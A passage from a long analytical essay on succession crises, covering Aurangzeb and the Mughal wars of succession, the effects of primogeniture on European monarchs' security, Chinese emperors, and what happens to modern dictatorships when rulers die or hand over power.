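Aurangzeb had Dara executed in 1659 as a heretic. He had Murad executed in 1661 for the murder of an official, after getting the official's sons to petition for his execution. He also ordered the death of Dara's eldest son, who had commanded armies. He kept his other nephews under watch but supported them with stipends, and two of them married his daughters.

The brothers had tried to avoid a fight to the death by dividing the empire. Aurangzeb and Murad signed a contract in 1657 that promised Murad the north-west. The following spring Dara and Shuja made a similar agreement, and their sister Jahanara, acting for Shah Jahan, proposed splitting the empire five ways. In July Aurangzeb made Shuja a better offer than Dara had. None of these deals lasted. Aurangzeb imprisoned Murad within weeks of their joint victory. A prince strong enough to win half the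 empire could usually try for the rest, and nobody could make him keep an agreement.

Shah Jahan spent his last eight years as a prisoner in Agra fort. Aurangzeb claimed that his father no longer ruled effectively and so had no right to rule. But nobles who disliked Aurangzeb could try to restore Shah Jahan as long as he lived. Rezavi's Blast from the Past gives this as one reason Aurangzeb was so generous to these nobles at first. Jaswant Singh had fought him at Dharmat, then joined him, then attacked his camp at three in the morning on the eve of the battle of Khajwa. Aurangzeb still raised him to one of the highest ranks and twice made him governor of Gujarat.

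### Faruqui's case for rivalry

Faruqui (2012) sees such treatment as part of how the empire worked, and argues that princely intrigue, rebellion and war "actually helped spread, deepen and mobilise Mughal power". He starts with what a prince had to do for decades before any war began.

A Mughal prince came of age in his teens and received an enormous income, which he used to support a household of 20,000 to 40,000 people. According to Dawn's report of a 2015 talk by Faruqui in Karachi, Shah Jahan's income was $150 million a year by the time he took the throne. A prince knew he would one day need an army, so he married into useful families and made friends wherever his father posted him. Aurangzeb served as governor in the Deccan (twice), Gujarat and Multan between 1635 and 1657, and led campaigns as far away as Balkh, in what is now Afghanistan.

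Princes also looked for supporters among people who did not yet serve the empire, a point Zameer stresses in reporting a talk that Faruqui gave at Harvard in 2014. A local chief who distrusted the emperor might still join an ambitious prince and enter the empire through him. With three or four princes competing, the dynasty recruited in several regions at once.

After a war of succession, the winner usually spared the losers' followers and took them into his own service. The violence was supposed to stop when a rebel prince died. In the Ottoman war of 1512–13, by contrast, many of the princes' supporters died with them. Because a Mughal noble who backed the wrong prince had a good chance of keeping his life and even his career, princes could recruit supporters more easily, but those supporters could also desert more easily, as some of Dara's did.

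Faruqui adds that the contest rewarded ability. Dara had lived comfortably at court and had little experience of war, and he lost to a brother who had been governing and fighting since his teens. Primogeniture, which gives the throne to the eldest child, usually the eldest son, would have made Dara emperor.

The argument explains why a dynasty could survive such bloody successions, but few cases exist to test it. Between 1585, when Akbar ended the princes' territories, and Aurangzeb's death in 1707, the empire went through only two wars among rival heirs after an emperor had died or fallen ill, in 1627–28 and 1657–59. It prospered after both. This is evidence against the idea that a war of succession was bound to ruin the state, but the empire might have done as well or better without the wars. Aurangzeb's kindness to Jaswant Singh is also ambiguous. He may have been following a custom of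 absorbing enemies or acting out of fear, as a usurper whose father was still alive.

The contest also tested only some of the abilities an emperor needed. Aurangzeb excelled at civil war, but he spent the last 25 years of his reign on a war in the Deccan that he could not win.

### What the wars cost

The historian Jadunath Sarkar estimated that nearly 6,000 men died on the imperial side at Dharmat alone, most of them Rajputs. The political damage is harder to measure. Aurangzeb was the first Mughal to imprison a reigning emperor, and Rezavi's Blast from the Past argues that this weakened the monarchy itself. Having done so also made Aurangzeb suspicious of his sons. He was reluctant to give them great resources, and they came to power less well trained than his generation had been.

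The same account also connects the war of succession to the empire's later decline. Aurangzeb had justified taking the throne by claiming to be more vigorous than his father, so he had to prove it by conquering new territory, which strained the treasury. This may well explain some of the campaigns of his first ten years. It is less convincing for the Deccan war, the most damaging, which began more than twenty years after he took power. Aurangzeb had also wanted to conquer the Deccan in the 1650s, before he had a disputed title to defend.

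*Mogul Wars of Succession* (Hambly 2023) treats the struggles from 1657 to 1720 as a single series that reduced central authority and opened the way for the empire to fragment. But in the 1660s and 1670s the empire was growing richer and still fairly well ordered. The wars after 1707 did much more damage than the war of 1657–59, so something must have changed in between.

### An emperor of 88 and his heirs

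One change was that the emperor had grown very old. Aurangzeb was born in November 1618 and died in early March 1707, aged 88. Dawn gives his age as 91, which can also be right, since 88 solar years make about 91 Islamic lunar years of about 354 days each.

Dawn also reports Faruqui as saying that when Aurangzeb died, his sons were in their sixties, his grandsons were in their forties, and 23 princes were competing in a system meant for two to five. But only the eldest of the three surviving sons, Mu'azzam, was in his sixties. He was 63, or 64 according to Asian Review of Books' *Aurangzeb 'Alamgir and the Mughal Empire*, a review of Faruqui's new biography. A'zam was 53 and Kam Bakhsh about 40. The oldest grandsons were in their forties. The number 23 is plausible as a count of grown princes, since Faruqui counts nine adult grandsons in 1700 and notes that great-grandsons were coming of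 age by 1707. However, only the three sons fought for the throne themselves in 1707–09, and other princes fought alongside their fathers.

Aurangzeb kept his throne through all this, which his father had failed to do. After his son Akbar rebelled unsuccessfully in 1681, no son seriously threatened him. Faruqui explains in his 2026 biography that Aurangzeb played his sons off against each other and against their own sons, and built up loyal nobles as a counterweight. He also relied increasingly on the women and eunuchs of the palace. He imprisoned Mu'azzam from 1687 to 1695 for undermining the war in the Deccan, then restored him as nominal heir but never let him return to court. Aurangzeb believed his father had fallen because he openly favoured Dara, and did not want to repeat the mistake.

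These methods protected Aurangzeb by weakening the princes. When his sons ran short of money near the end of his reign, he mostly left them to manage alone. A prince who could not pay a large household could not recruit across the empire, so the recruiting that Faruqui credits with building Mughal power was fading before Aurangzeb died. Nobles and palace officials gained influence as the princes lost it.

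Aurangzeb tried to spare his sons another war. He supposedly left a will under his pillow that divided the empire among them. A'zam responded to the idea of a division with a verse in which he offered his brother Mu'azzam everything from the palace roof up to the heavens and kept everything below for himself.

### Six emperors in twelve years

Mu'azzam defeated and killed A'zam near Agra in June 1707 and became emperor as Bahadur Shah. Kam Bakhsh refused an offer to share the empire and died of wounds from a battle near Hyderabad in January 1709. So far this looked like earlier wars, and like earlier winners, Bahadur Shah took his rival A'zam's leading supporters into his service, including an able general named Zulfiqar Khan.

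But Bahadur Shah was an old man. The three emperors before him had come to the throne in their thirties and reigned for 22, 30 and 49 years. Bahadur Shah died in 1712, less than five years after his accession, and his four sons went to war. Zulfiqar Khan helped three of them destroy the strongest, then helped the eldest, Jahandar Shah, defeat the other two. Within a year Jahandar's nephew Farrukhsiyar had overthrown him with the help of two noble brothers, the Sayyids of Barha. In 1719 the Sayyids deposed and killed Farrukhsiyar. They enthroned two sickly young princes, who each died within months, and then another prince, Muhammad Shah.

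The empire had four emperors from 1556 to 1707 and six from 1707 to 1719. Three brothers fought for the throne in 1707 and four in 1712, no more than in 1657, so the number of rivals does not explain those two wars. The age of the heirs explains more. Aurangzeb lived so long that his successor had little time left, and another succession followed almost at once. This effect depends on heirs aging normally while they wait. Having several generations of adult heirs did matter in 1713, since Farrukhsiyar, Aurangzeb's great-grandson, was already a grown man with his own followers.

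In 1658 the nobles had chosen among princes who had their own armies and treasuries, but by 1719 the Sayyids could enthrone princes who had neither. Hambly describes many of the rulers after Aurangzeb as pawns of powerful courtiers, but the courtiers always put a Mughal on the throne. According to *A Century of Political Decline*, men who seized Mughal territory in the eighteenth century were still eager for recognition from Delhi, and the East India Company minted coins in the emperor's name until 1835.

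### Money and revolt

The empire's troubles began before these wars, when there had been no war of succession for more than thirty years. In May 1690 the Marathas, the Mughals' main opponents in the Deccan, captured the Mughal general Rustam Khan and held him for ransom. Faruqui treats this as the first of many defeats and the start of a slow collapse.

The Deccan campaigns used up men and money without producing secure revenue. Mughal officers drew much of their pay from taxes on land assigned to them, and Aurangzeb bent the rules to keep his armies in the south supplied. Nobles became poorer, and government in the north got worse while the emperor was away. Asian Review of Books compares the empire to a Ponzi scheme, in which Aurangzeb bought loyalty with ranks and gifts until he had too little left to give and those he disappointed revolted. India was growing richer from trade, but much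 of the new wealth belonged to merchants and bankers whom the Mughals had trouble taxing. Some financed regional rulers who were breaking away from the empire.

The decline therefore more likely began with financial trouble and revolt than with the succession wars. The wars made it worse, and they did more harm because money was short. A winner could absorb his brothers' followers only if he had offices and income to give them. Shah Jahan and Aurangzeb had both, but their successors had to reward a new set of supporters in 1707, 1712 and again in 1713, while they were losing control of provinces.

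Aurangzeb's long life contributed to both problems. Asian Review of Books suggests that living too long was perhaps his biggest error, and quotes Faruqui's judgement that if he had died in the late 1680s or early 1690s, he might have been remembered as the greatest Mughal emperor. A new emperor in 1690 would have been in his forties at most and would have had a fuller treasury and a chance to end the war in the Deccan. He might not have taken that chance, and he would probably have had to fight his brothers first. Instead, Aurangzeb continued the failing war for another 17 years, and no son was strong enough to stop him.

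## Fixed rules of inheritance in Europe, 1000 to 1800

Shah Jahan's choice of Dara failed partly because Mughal custom gave Dara's brothers an equal right to the throne. Over several centuries, most of Europe's monarchies took that right away from younger sons by adopting primogeniture. Nobles could then work out who the next king would be without waiting for the current king to choose him.

Two other arrangements were common in Europe in 1000. In elective monarchies, such as Anglo-Saxon England and the Holy Roman Empire, the elite chose the king, usually from the royal family, and could look for a man fit to lead an army. In Poland and Kiev the throne passed by seniority, so an adult was nearly always ready to take over. Only a few states, all on the Iberian Peninsula, practised primogeniture at the time, but by 1801 every surviving European monarchy had adopted it. Because Europe had many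 monarchies and some of them switched rules, its history provides better evidence than the Ottoman case about the effects of seniority itself.

### Who lost the throne

Kokkonen and Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. They did not count natural deaths, voluntary abdications, deaths in foreign wars or murders known only from rumour. They treated a child king as the ruler even while a regent governed for him. Their elective group also includes states where the monarch appointed his heir, as in Russia under Peter the Great. Montesquieu thought this arrangement made the throne "as tottering as the succession is arbitrary".

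| | Primogeniture | Election | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Mean reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Mean age at accession | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Mean age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

The shares understate the difference, because a king who reigns for 22 years has more time to lose his throne than one who reigns for nine. A better measure is the hazard of deposition, the chance per year that a ruler still on the throne is deposed. Dividing each share by the mean reign gives a hazard of roughly 0.7% under primogeniture, 4% under election and 6% under seniority.

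Some of this difference could be due to timing, because primogeniture spread while the killing of kings was becoming rarer anyway. Manuel Eisner, whom Kokkonen and Sundell cite, found that murders of European rulers fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. Reigns had also begun to lengthen centuries before primogeniture became widespread. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore used a statistical model that allows for trends over time. In this model, compared with election, the hazard of deposition was 75% lower under primogeniture and about twice as high under seniority.

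They then added controls for parliaments, the branch of Christianity, foreign threats and the age of the state. The hazard under primogeniture was still 63% lower than under election, and 62% lower when they also controlled for whether the previous monarch had lost his throne. That last control is a hard test, since a bad succession rule may have caused the earlier deposition too. But with the controls, the difference between seniority and election became too small to distinguish from chance. It stayed large when they used an older list of depositions by John Morby, which leaves out most murders and deaths in civil war.

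Twelve of the states changed their rule during the period, so Kokkonen and Sundell could also compare each state only with itself. This rules out lasting differences between states, such as geography, as an explanation. Compared with periods of election, the hazard of deposition was 66% lower in periods of primogeniture and 2.6 times as high in periods of seniority. States with a parliament had half the hazard of states without one, but within a state, the hazard did not clearly differ between periods with and without a parliament.

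Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that the crown-prince problem endangered monarchs more than the coordination problem did. A king was safer with no clear successor than with one about his own age. The evidence for this is thinner than for primogeniture, because only 124 of the monarchs ruled under seniority. But it makes it more likely that the Ottoman turn to seniority contributed to the depositions after 1603, along with the boy sultans and the idle armies.

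### Why a much younger heir can wait

A simple calculation shows how much the age gap matters to Tullock's argument about patient sons. Suppose the king and his heir will both die at the same age. An heir who waits will then reign for g years, where g is the age gap between them. If the king has t years left to live, a successful coup today gives the heir g + t years on the throne, and a failed one gives him nothing. A coup is worth more than waiting if its chance of success, p, satisfies

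p > g / (g + t)

If a king has ten years to live, an heir 22.3 years younger, the average gap under primogeniture, should rebel only if his chance of success is above 69%. For an heir 9.6 years younger, the average gap under seniority, the threshold is 49%. The threshold also falls the longer the king has left to live, so even a son might have reason to rebel against a ruler who did not age. The calculation leaves out the value an heir places on his own life, which would make him more cautious at any age.

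Kokkonen and Sundell tested this by looking at who actually succeeded each monarch. The ages of all the designated heirs would have made a better test, but for many states nobody can identify those heirs. Monarchs followed by a brother were about four times as likely to have been deposed as monarchs followed by a son. When they included the successor's kinship in the model, the advantage of primogeniture over election shrank from 58% to 48%, as expected if having a son as heir accounts for part of the protection.

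The way a reign ends affects who comes next, which weakens this test. Jahandar Shah's nephew succeeded him by overthrowing him, which does not show that nephews make dangerous heirs. A king who loses his throne at 30 is also much less likely to have a grown son to follow him than a king who dies in bed at 60. The age gaps in the table have the same flaw because they are also based on the successors who actually took the throne. Kokkonen and Sundell accept that their test is not definitive. The evidence that primogeniture protected kings is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it did so because heirs were patient.

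The youth of kings under primogeniture may also help explain why they were deposed less often. For each extra year of age at accession, a king's risk of deposition was about 2% higher, perhaps because nobles expected a young king to reward them for longer. This link was not clear when Morby's list of depositions was used.

A large age gap between ruler and heir is not enough by itself to stop the heir from overthrowing the ruler. Selim I and Aurangzeb were each a generation younger than their fathers, and both overthrew them. Neither could count on inheriting if he waited, and each expected to die if a brother won the throne. Primogeniture gave an eldest son both the prospect of a long reign and good reason to believe he would inherit.

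### Whether secure kings chose primogeniture

A king who already dominated his nobles could more easily make them accept his son. If such kings were the ones who introduced primogeniture, the rule would be more a sign of security than a cause of it. Comparing each state with itself over time does not rule this out, because a dynasty could have grown stronger first and then changed the rule.

The way Kokkonen and Sundell classified succession laws may add to the problem. They counted a law only if the next succession followed it and the new monarch survived his first year on the throne. This sensibly excludes laws that existed only on paper, but it also excludes any attempt at primogeniture that rivals defeated immediately, which makes the rule look safer than it was. They got similar results when they counted long periods in which eldest sons inherited in practice, but a long run of such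 successions is itself a sign of stability.

The evidence suggests that primogeniture arose where kings were weak. *The Politics of Succession* (Kokkonen, Møller and Sundell 2022) connects its rise to the divided power and rudimentary royal administrations of western Europe in the early Middle Ages. The historian Evelyn Cecil suggested in 1895 that vassals started leaving everything to one son as the authority of Charlemagne's successors declined, because a divided estate was hard to defend. *Storm from the Steppes* (Smith 2025), a study of more than 300 dynasties across Europe and Asia, treats Cecil's explanation as consistent with more recent research.

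The Catholic Church also helped, unintentionally, by limiting kings to one wife at a time. Kokkonen and Sundell argue in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* that this left a king with fewer sons to disinherit, and sometimes only one. He also had no rival wives competing to put their own sons first in line, as a sultan might.

This history explains the first adopters better than the later ones. Many monarchs pushed for primogeniture once it was established elsewhere, and some may well have been strong already. Security and primogeniture probably reinforced each other, but no study has measured how much each contributed.

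### Civil wars after a natural death

A civil war can cause a succession by killing the king, so it is hard to tell whether successions cause civil wars by counting how often the two occur together. Kokkonen and Sundell's finding that civil war became more likely after natural deaths avoids this problem, because politics does not determine when a king dies of illness or old age. According to the abstract that Opalo quotes, the risk was lower under primogeniture, and wars of succession became far rarer when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. Looking at natural deaths does not solve the earlier problem, however, because it does not explain why some states had primogeniture and others did not.

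Longer reigns also helped, because they made successions less frequent. At the average reign lengths in the table, a state would have about five successions a century under primogeniture, eight under election and eleven under seniority. Frequency matters even for governments that handle each change of leader fairly well. *The Changing of the Guard*, by Cornell, Knutsen and colleagues, finds that some relatively democratic systems have had a higher overall risk of succession-related civil war than some autocracies, mainly because they change leaders so often.

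Primogeniture worked best when the king had a grown son, but only 56% of monarchs under primogeniture had a son succeed them. *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* describes how the Church's restrictions on adoption, divorce and remarriage made it harder for a European ruler without a son to obtain an heir. Monogamy, which made it easier to choose one son, could therefore also leave a dynasty without any. The Capetian kings of France passed the crown from father to son for some 300 years, but their direct male line died out in 1328. A dispute over whether the throne could pass through a woman then led to the Hundred Years' War.

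A king could also die while his sons were still children. The eldest inherited even if he was an infant, and the reigns of child kings almost always brought instability, according to Oxford University Press's blog. Election and seniority could avoid this by giving the throne to an adult instead.

### Relatives as protection

Although brothers were dangerous heirs, living relatives also helped kings keep their thrones. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that in 27 European monarchies, kings with more living relatives were less likely to be deposed, because relatives protected them against the rest of the elite. Ottoman sultans, by contrast, acted for two centuries on the belief that a ruler was better off without brothers.

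A king's male relatives mainly reduced the risk that someone outside the family would depose him, and they also made civil war less likely. His female relatives reduced the risk that either outsiders or family members would depose him, probably because a sister or daughter could bring him an ally by marriage but could seldom take the throne herself. Shah Jahan gave up this support by forbidding his adult daughters to marry.

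The finding is compatible with the danger of seniority. A brother has a reason to remove the king if he stands to inherit, but if the king's sons come before him, he may owe his position to the king's survival. In an earlier version of the study, Kokkonen and colleagues reported that having more relatives stopped protecting kings much in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when kings were acquiring larger armies and modern administrations. Hired officials and soldiers could by then do some of the work that kings had needed their families for.

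Kings may have stayed at peace with each other for longer while a relative they shared was alive. In *A Network of Thrones*, Benzell and Cooke (2021) found that between 1495 and 1918, wars between two European rulers became more frequent and lasted longer after a shared relative died for reasons unconnected with politics.

### The price of choosing by birth

The economist Mancur Olson wrote that there was a "near-zero probability" that a king's son would be the most talented person for the job. Kings led armies, so a less able heir could weaken a state's defence. States with primogeniture lost more monarchs to foreign enemies than other states did in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, and fewer in the centuries that followed. Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state with itself over time and found that primogeniture at first raised the risk that foreigners would depose the king, and lowered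 it only after 200 to 300 years.

They suggest that inexperienced or inept kings weakened these states in war, until the benefits of internal peace had built up enough to outweigh this. The explanation is reasonable, but they had no direct data on how well the kings fought. The early figures also depend on a small number of states, because few practised primogeniture in the eleventh century. If the explanation is right, nobles had a sensible reason to resist primogeniture, since they would have lived through the military weakness and only their great-grandchildren would have benefited from the peace.

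States with primogeniture survived more often. Of the 19 that used it throughout their existence, ten were still independent in 1800. Eight of the other nine joined other states peacefully, mostly through dynastic unions, and the ninth, Mallorca, was conquered. All 11 states that kept to election or seniority had disappeared by 1800, nine of them by conquest. Poland adopted primogeniture in 1791, but its neighbours conquered it before the new law could take effect.

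Three of the nine conquered states, the Byzantine Empire, Serbia and Bosnia, fell to the Ottomans under Mehmed II, whose dynasty settled its successions by killing brothers rather than by primogeniture. These three states may have fallen because of where they were, so their conquest is not clear evidence that primogeniture prevailed because it made states stronger.

Smith offers an explanation that fits both the European and the Ottoman experience. Across Europe and Asia, rulers reigned for just over 15 years on average in dynasties where sons succeeded fathers, and for about six years in other dynasties. But father-to-son succession tended to disappear within reach of the cavalry armies of Inner Asia. Cavalry commanders could easily take their horsemen to another patron, so a ruler had to be a proven adult leader to keep them, which a boy who inherited the throne was not. Smith rated each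 dynasty's reliance on such cavalry on a three-point scale, and each additional point was associated with a chance of father-to-son succession about 30 percentage points lower.

In India, where father-to-son succession had once been common, conquerors from the north replaced it with their own customs. Western Europe was too far away for them to do the same there. On this account, primogeniture promoted internal peace almost everywhere, but it helped a state survive only where the state could withstand having a mediocre general as its ruler.

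### Emperors with many sons

Chinese emperors had many consorts and so seldom lacked a son. *Sons and Lovers* (Wang 2018) compares more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe between 1000 and 1800 and finds that the Chinese ones stayed in power longer, by 12 years in the eighteenth century. Emperors with more male heirs also faced fewer palace coups. Among the Mughals, however, having many sons led to many rival armies, so the number of sons cannot be all that matters. The difference may be that Chinese custom usually singled out one son as heir, though emperors sometimes changed their minds and demoted the crown prince, as Zhou's study shows.

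The 12-year figure is uncertain because only four emperors ruled China during the eighteenth century, and two of them reigned for about 60 years each. Wang (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, gives an average of almost 20 years for that century and calls it "on par with European monarchs". *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an unsigned web page that charts his later data, shows that Chinese and European rulers differed more clearly in their risk of being deposed than in how long they reigned. Around 1000, elites deposed about 55% of Chinese rulers and 46% of European ones. By 1800, the shares were about 20% in China and 30% in Europe.

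Wang's explanation has changed too. According to the Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power*, he now argues that emperors became safer by breaking up the networks that let powerful families act together. This also weakened the state, because the same families had helped run it. If he is right, sons account for less of the emperors' security than his earlier work suggested.

Late imperial China was also much safer for rulers than earlier periods of Chinese history. *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin, 2026) counts 1,948 rulers of Chinese states between 1046 BCE and 1911 CE, including those of the many small kingdoms that existed when the country was divided. More than a third of them died by murder or forced suicide. Peasant uprisings caused only 1.4% of these deaths, and the rulers' relatives and trusted ministers caused the rest.

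### The monarchies that remain

Primogeniture seems to have kept its advantage in the few absolute monarchies that survived into the twentieth century. Kokkonen and Sundell examined nine of them up to 2010. In Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco, which practise primogeniture, none of the 11 monarchs lost the throne to members of his own elite. In the other six, where ruling families combined seniority, appointment and election, 11 of 33 did. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of the rule from anything else that made their monarchs secure. The founder of modern Saudi Arabia feared that a disputed succession under his kingdom's mixed system would destroy the state, as one had before.

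## What happens when a modern dictator dies or hands over power

*When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) studied all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012, and found that usually very little changed afterwards. On Herz's reasoning, such deaths should often start a fight for power, because most dictators since 1945 have had no rule of inheritance. They took power through a coup, a party or a rigged election, and most avoid naming an heir.

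Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* gives the main figures, comparing dictators' deaths in office with every other way autocrats left power, such as coups, revolts and term limits.

| | After a natural death in office | After any other exit |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |

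About ten of the 79 regimes therefore fell within a year or so. A new dictatorship replaced roughly seven of them, and a democracy replaced three. In an earlier essay, *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz put the share of surviving regimes at 92%. The two figures differ by about four regimes.

### Why supporters close ranks

People stage a coup or revolt to get rid of a ruler, and often his regime too. But a ruler who dies of natural causes in office leaves behind people who chose to support him until the end and still have their privileges. According to the study quoted in *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a university press release, they have "a strong incentive to converge on the selection of a successor".

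The two generals in the invented case had the same incentive, and once the ruler was dead they could discuss his replacement without looking like plotters. Herz may have been right that planning for a ruler's death is dangerous, but he may have overestimated the danger after it.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also point to the time these rulers had to prepare. Those who died in office had governed for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. Many had used the time to build a ruling party, which gives ambitious people a career within the regime and a place to bargain over the next leader. A party can also constrain a new leader. Bashar al-Assad began his rule in Syria in 2000 by releasing political prisoners and loosening controls on the press, but influential men from his father's regime blocked him from going further.

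### Which rulers live to die in office

These figures do not show that a dictator's death is harmless. If a ruler's supporters are ready to fight over the succession, or abandon him because he is ill, he may lose power before he dies, and his case will then count among the other exits.

Counts of rulers who died in office leave out succession crises that happened while the ruler was alive, such as Zimbabwe's. In 2016 Kendall-Taylor and Frantz thought the country faced a higher than usual risk of instability if Robert Mugabe died in office, since he was 92 and protesters had been challenging his government for months. Instead, the army removed him in 2017 because he seemed to be preparing his wife, Grace, to succeed him.

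Comparing deaths with other exits also makes deaths look safer for regimes than they are. A revolution or lost election that removes a dictator often brings down the regime at the same time, so the survival rate after "other exits" is low partly by definition. The gap is much smaller among regimes that were intact a year after the leader left. About 87% of those whose ruler had died were still in power four years later, compared with 74% of the rest.

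A better comparison is with ordinary years, in which the ruler neither dies nor falls. Geddes and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this. They cover 280 autocratic regimes over 4,587 country-years, so even if every regime had ended by 2010, the average risk of collapse would have been about 6% a year. The 13% that fell after a ruler's death is about twice that. The ratio is uncertain, because there were only ten collapses and "the following year" may cover more than twelve months. Still, it suggests that a ruler's death adds some danger, though far less than a coup does.

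This helps reconcile the modern figures with Kokkonen and Sundell's finding that natural deaths made civil war more likely in Europe. A ruler's natural death can be more dangerous than an uneventful year but still safer than an overthrow. The two studies also measure different harms, since a regime can survive a civil war or fall without one.

### Long reigns and loyal supporters

A long reign may not make a regime strong enough to survive its ruler. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022), later work by the same researchers, covers autocrats other than monarchs who were in power between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for 20 years or more, death ended 31% of reigns, protests 24% and coups 10%. A year after such rulers left, by whatever route, the same regime was still in power in only 45% of cases. A new dictatorship had replaced it in 31% and a democracy in 24%.

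If 87% of the regimes whose long-serving ruler died were intact a year later, as in the earlier study, they would account for about 27 of the 45 percentage points. The other 18 would come from the 69% of rulers who left in other ways, so only about a quarter of their regimes would have survived. This calculation is approximate because it mixes two periods and two samples. But it suggests that regimes can have very different prospects after equally long reigns, depending on how the ruler left.

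The difference is probably how united the rulers' supporters were. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that when a long-serving ruler died in office, his inner circle had usually agreed on using repression. In Uzbekistan, Islam Karimov's security services obeyed his orders to put down protests in Andijan with violence in 2005, and he ruled until he died in 2016. When protests or a coup forced a ruler out, senior figures had often deserted him beforehand. In Burkina Faso, several loyalists left Blaise Compaoré in 2010, four years before protesters drove him from office, and one of them founded what became the largest opposition party. Such unity would both keep a ruler in power until his death and help his supporters agree on a successor.

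### Strongmen, parties, juntas and royal houses

Supporters find it harder to agree when the regime is little more than one man and his followers. In the study of 79 deaths, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships, those without a strong party or army, collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of dictatorships with stronger institutions. Both percentages come from small numbers of cases, but the larger body of evidence on depositions shows the same pattern.

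Geddes and colleagues compared how often leaders and regimes fell in each kind of dictatorship, excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions. About 5% of monarchs lost power each year, while about 2% of monarchies fell. In military regimes, 16 to 20% of leaders lost power each year, depending on the data, and about 13% of the regimes fell. Dominant parties also replaced their leaders much more often than they lost power. But in personalist dictatorships, rulers and regimes fell at similar rates.

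A royal family can put another relative on the throne, and a junta can promote another officer. Royal families also seldom arrest or kill the rulers they remove. In a personalist dictatorship, the supporters owe their positions to one man, who has usually made sure nobody could replace him. Even so, nearly four in five of the highly personalised regimes in the study of leaders' deaths did not collapse. Many strongmen also govern with a party, which can choose a successor, as Ethiopia's did when Meles Zenawi died in 2012.

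### Guinea and Tanzania

Having a party on paper is not enough to ensure a peaceful transfer of power. Meng writes in *Constraining Dictatorship* that between 1946 and 2008 autocrats had a ruling party 87% of the time, a legislature 85% of the time and a constitution 93% of the time. Yet 44% of the transfers of power in autocracies were not peaceful. She counts a transfer as peaceful only if both the old leader's departure and the new leader's arrival follow regular procedures.

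She compares Guinea under Ahmed Sékou Touré with Tanzania under Julius Nyerere. After independence, both countries had a single party, an assembly that met regularly and elections held on schedule. Touré died in March 1984 in Cleveland, Ohio, where he had been flown for emergency heart surgery. About a week later the army seized power under Colonel Lansana Conté. It disbanded the party, dissolved the assembly and abolished the constitution. Conté ruled until he died in December 2008, and soldiers again took over within hours.

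In Tanzania Nyerere retired in 1985 and handed power to his chosen successor, Ali Hassan Mwinyi. The same party has governed ever since.

Meng attributes the difference to the limits each president accepted. Guinea's constitution had no clear procedure for replacing Touré. He had no defence minister for more than half his time in office, and the ministers he did appoint lasted less than three years on average. Tanzania's constitution names the vice-president as successor if the president dies, and presidents have seldom replaced their vice-presidents. A vice-president who stays in office for years gains money, followers and public recognition. Everybody then knows whom to support if the president dies or breaks his promises. Meng writes that a ruler who creates such a deputy gives someone else power that could be used against the ruler.

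Tanzania had to apply its succession rule in March 2021, when President John Magufuli died in office. Vice-President Samia Suluhu Hassan took the oath two days later, and no one used force to stop her.

The comparison does not show how much the rule itself achieved. Presidents may accept a strong deputy when their party is too well organised to ignore, and such a party might manage a succession well even without a constitutional clause. Primogeniture raises a similar problem, because secure kings may have found it easier to introduce.

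### Regimes that survived a violent succession

A regime can survive while its leading members imprison and kill each other. When Stalin died on 5 March 1953 without having named an heir, Georgy Malenkov became head of the government and Lavrenty Beria took charge of the police. Beria's colleagues feared him and had him arrested in June with the help of army officers, and he was dead by the end of the year. In February 1955 they forced Malenkov out as head of the government. Nikita Khrushchev, who became the dominant leader, survived an attempt to remove him in 1957 but lost power to his colleagues in 1964. The Communist Party ruled throughout and for another 27 years after Khrushchev's fall, so Stalin's death counts as one that the regime survived, even though it led to almost two years of uncertainty about who would rule.

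In Togo, Gnassingbé Eyadéma died on 5 February 2005 after 38 years in power. The constitution gave the presidency to the speaker of parliament until an election, but the speaker was abroad and could not return. The army gave power to Eyadéma's son Faure Gnassingbé, whom his father had made a minister in 2003, and parliament hurriedly changed the law to allow it. Neighbouring states objected so strongly that he stepped down within three weeks. He then won an election in April, which kept the family and its supporters in power. United Nations investigators estimated that the violence around the election killed between 400 and 500 people.

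Turkmenistan's transfer was much quieter. Saparmurat Niyazov, who had built a gold statue of himself in the capital and named months after himself and his mother, died in December 2006. Here too the speaker of parliament should have become acting president, but prosecutors opened a criminal case against him the same day, and the security council chose a deputy prime minister, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow, instead. Officials then removed a clause that barred an acting president from standing for election, and he won the presidency two months later. Niyazov's rule was about as personal as a dictatorship can be, but his officials still agreed on a replacement within hours.

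When Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, died in 2016, the chairman of the senate should have taken over under the constitution, but power went to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev.

In all three countries the insiders set aside the person the constitution named. This supports Meng's view that a rule helps only when it gives the named person real power. Naming a speaker of parliament who has no troops or followers does not settle whom a frightened general should obey, and the other insiders can remove the speaker at little risk. The three cases also show that insiders can manage without a legal successor if those who control the police and army agree.

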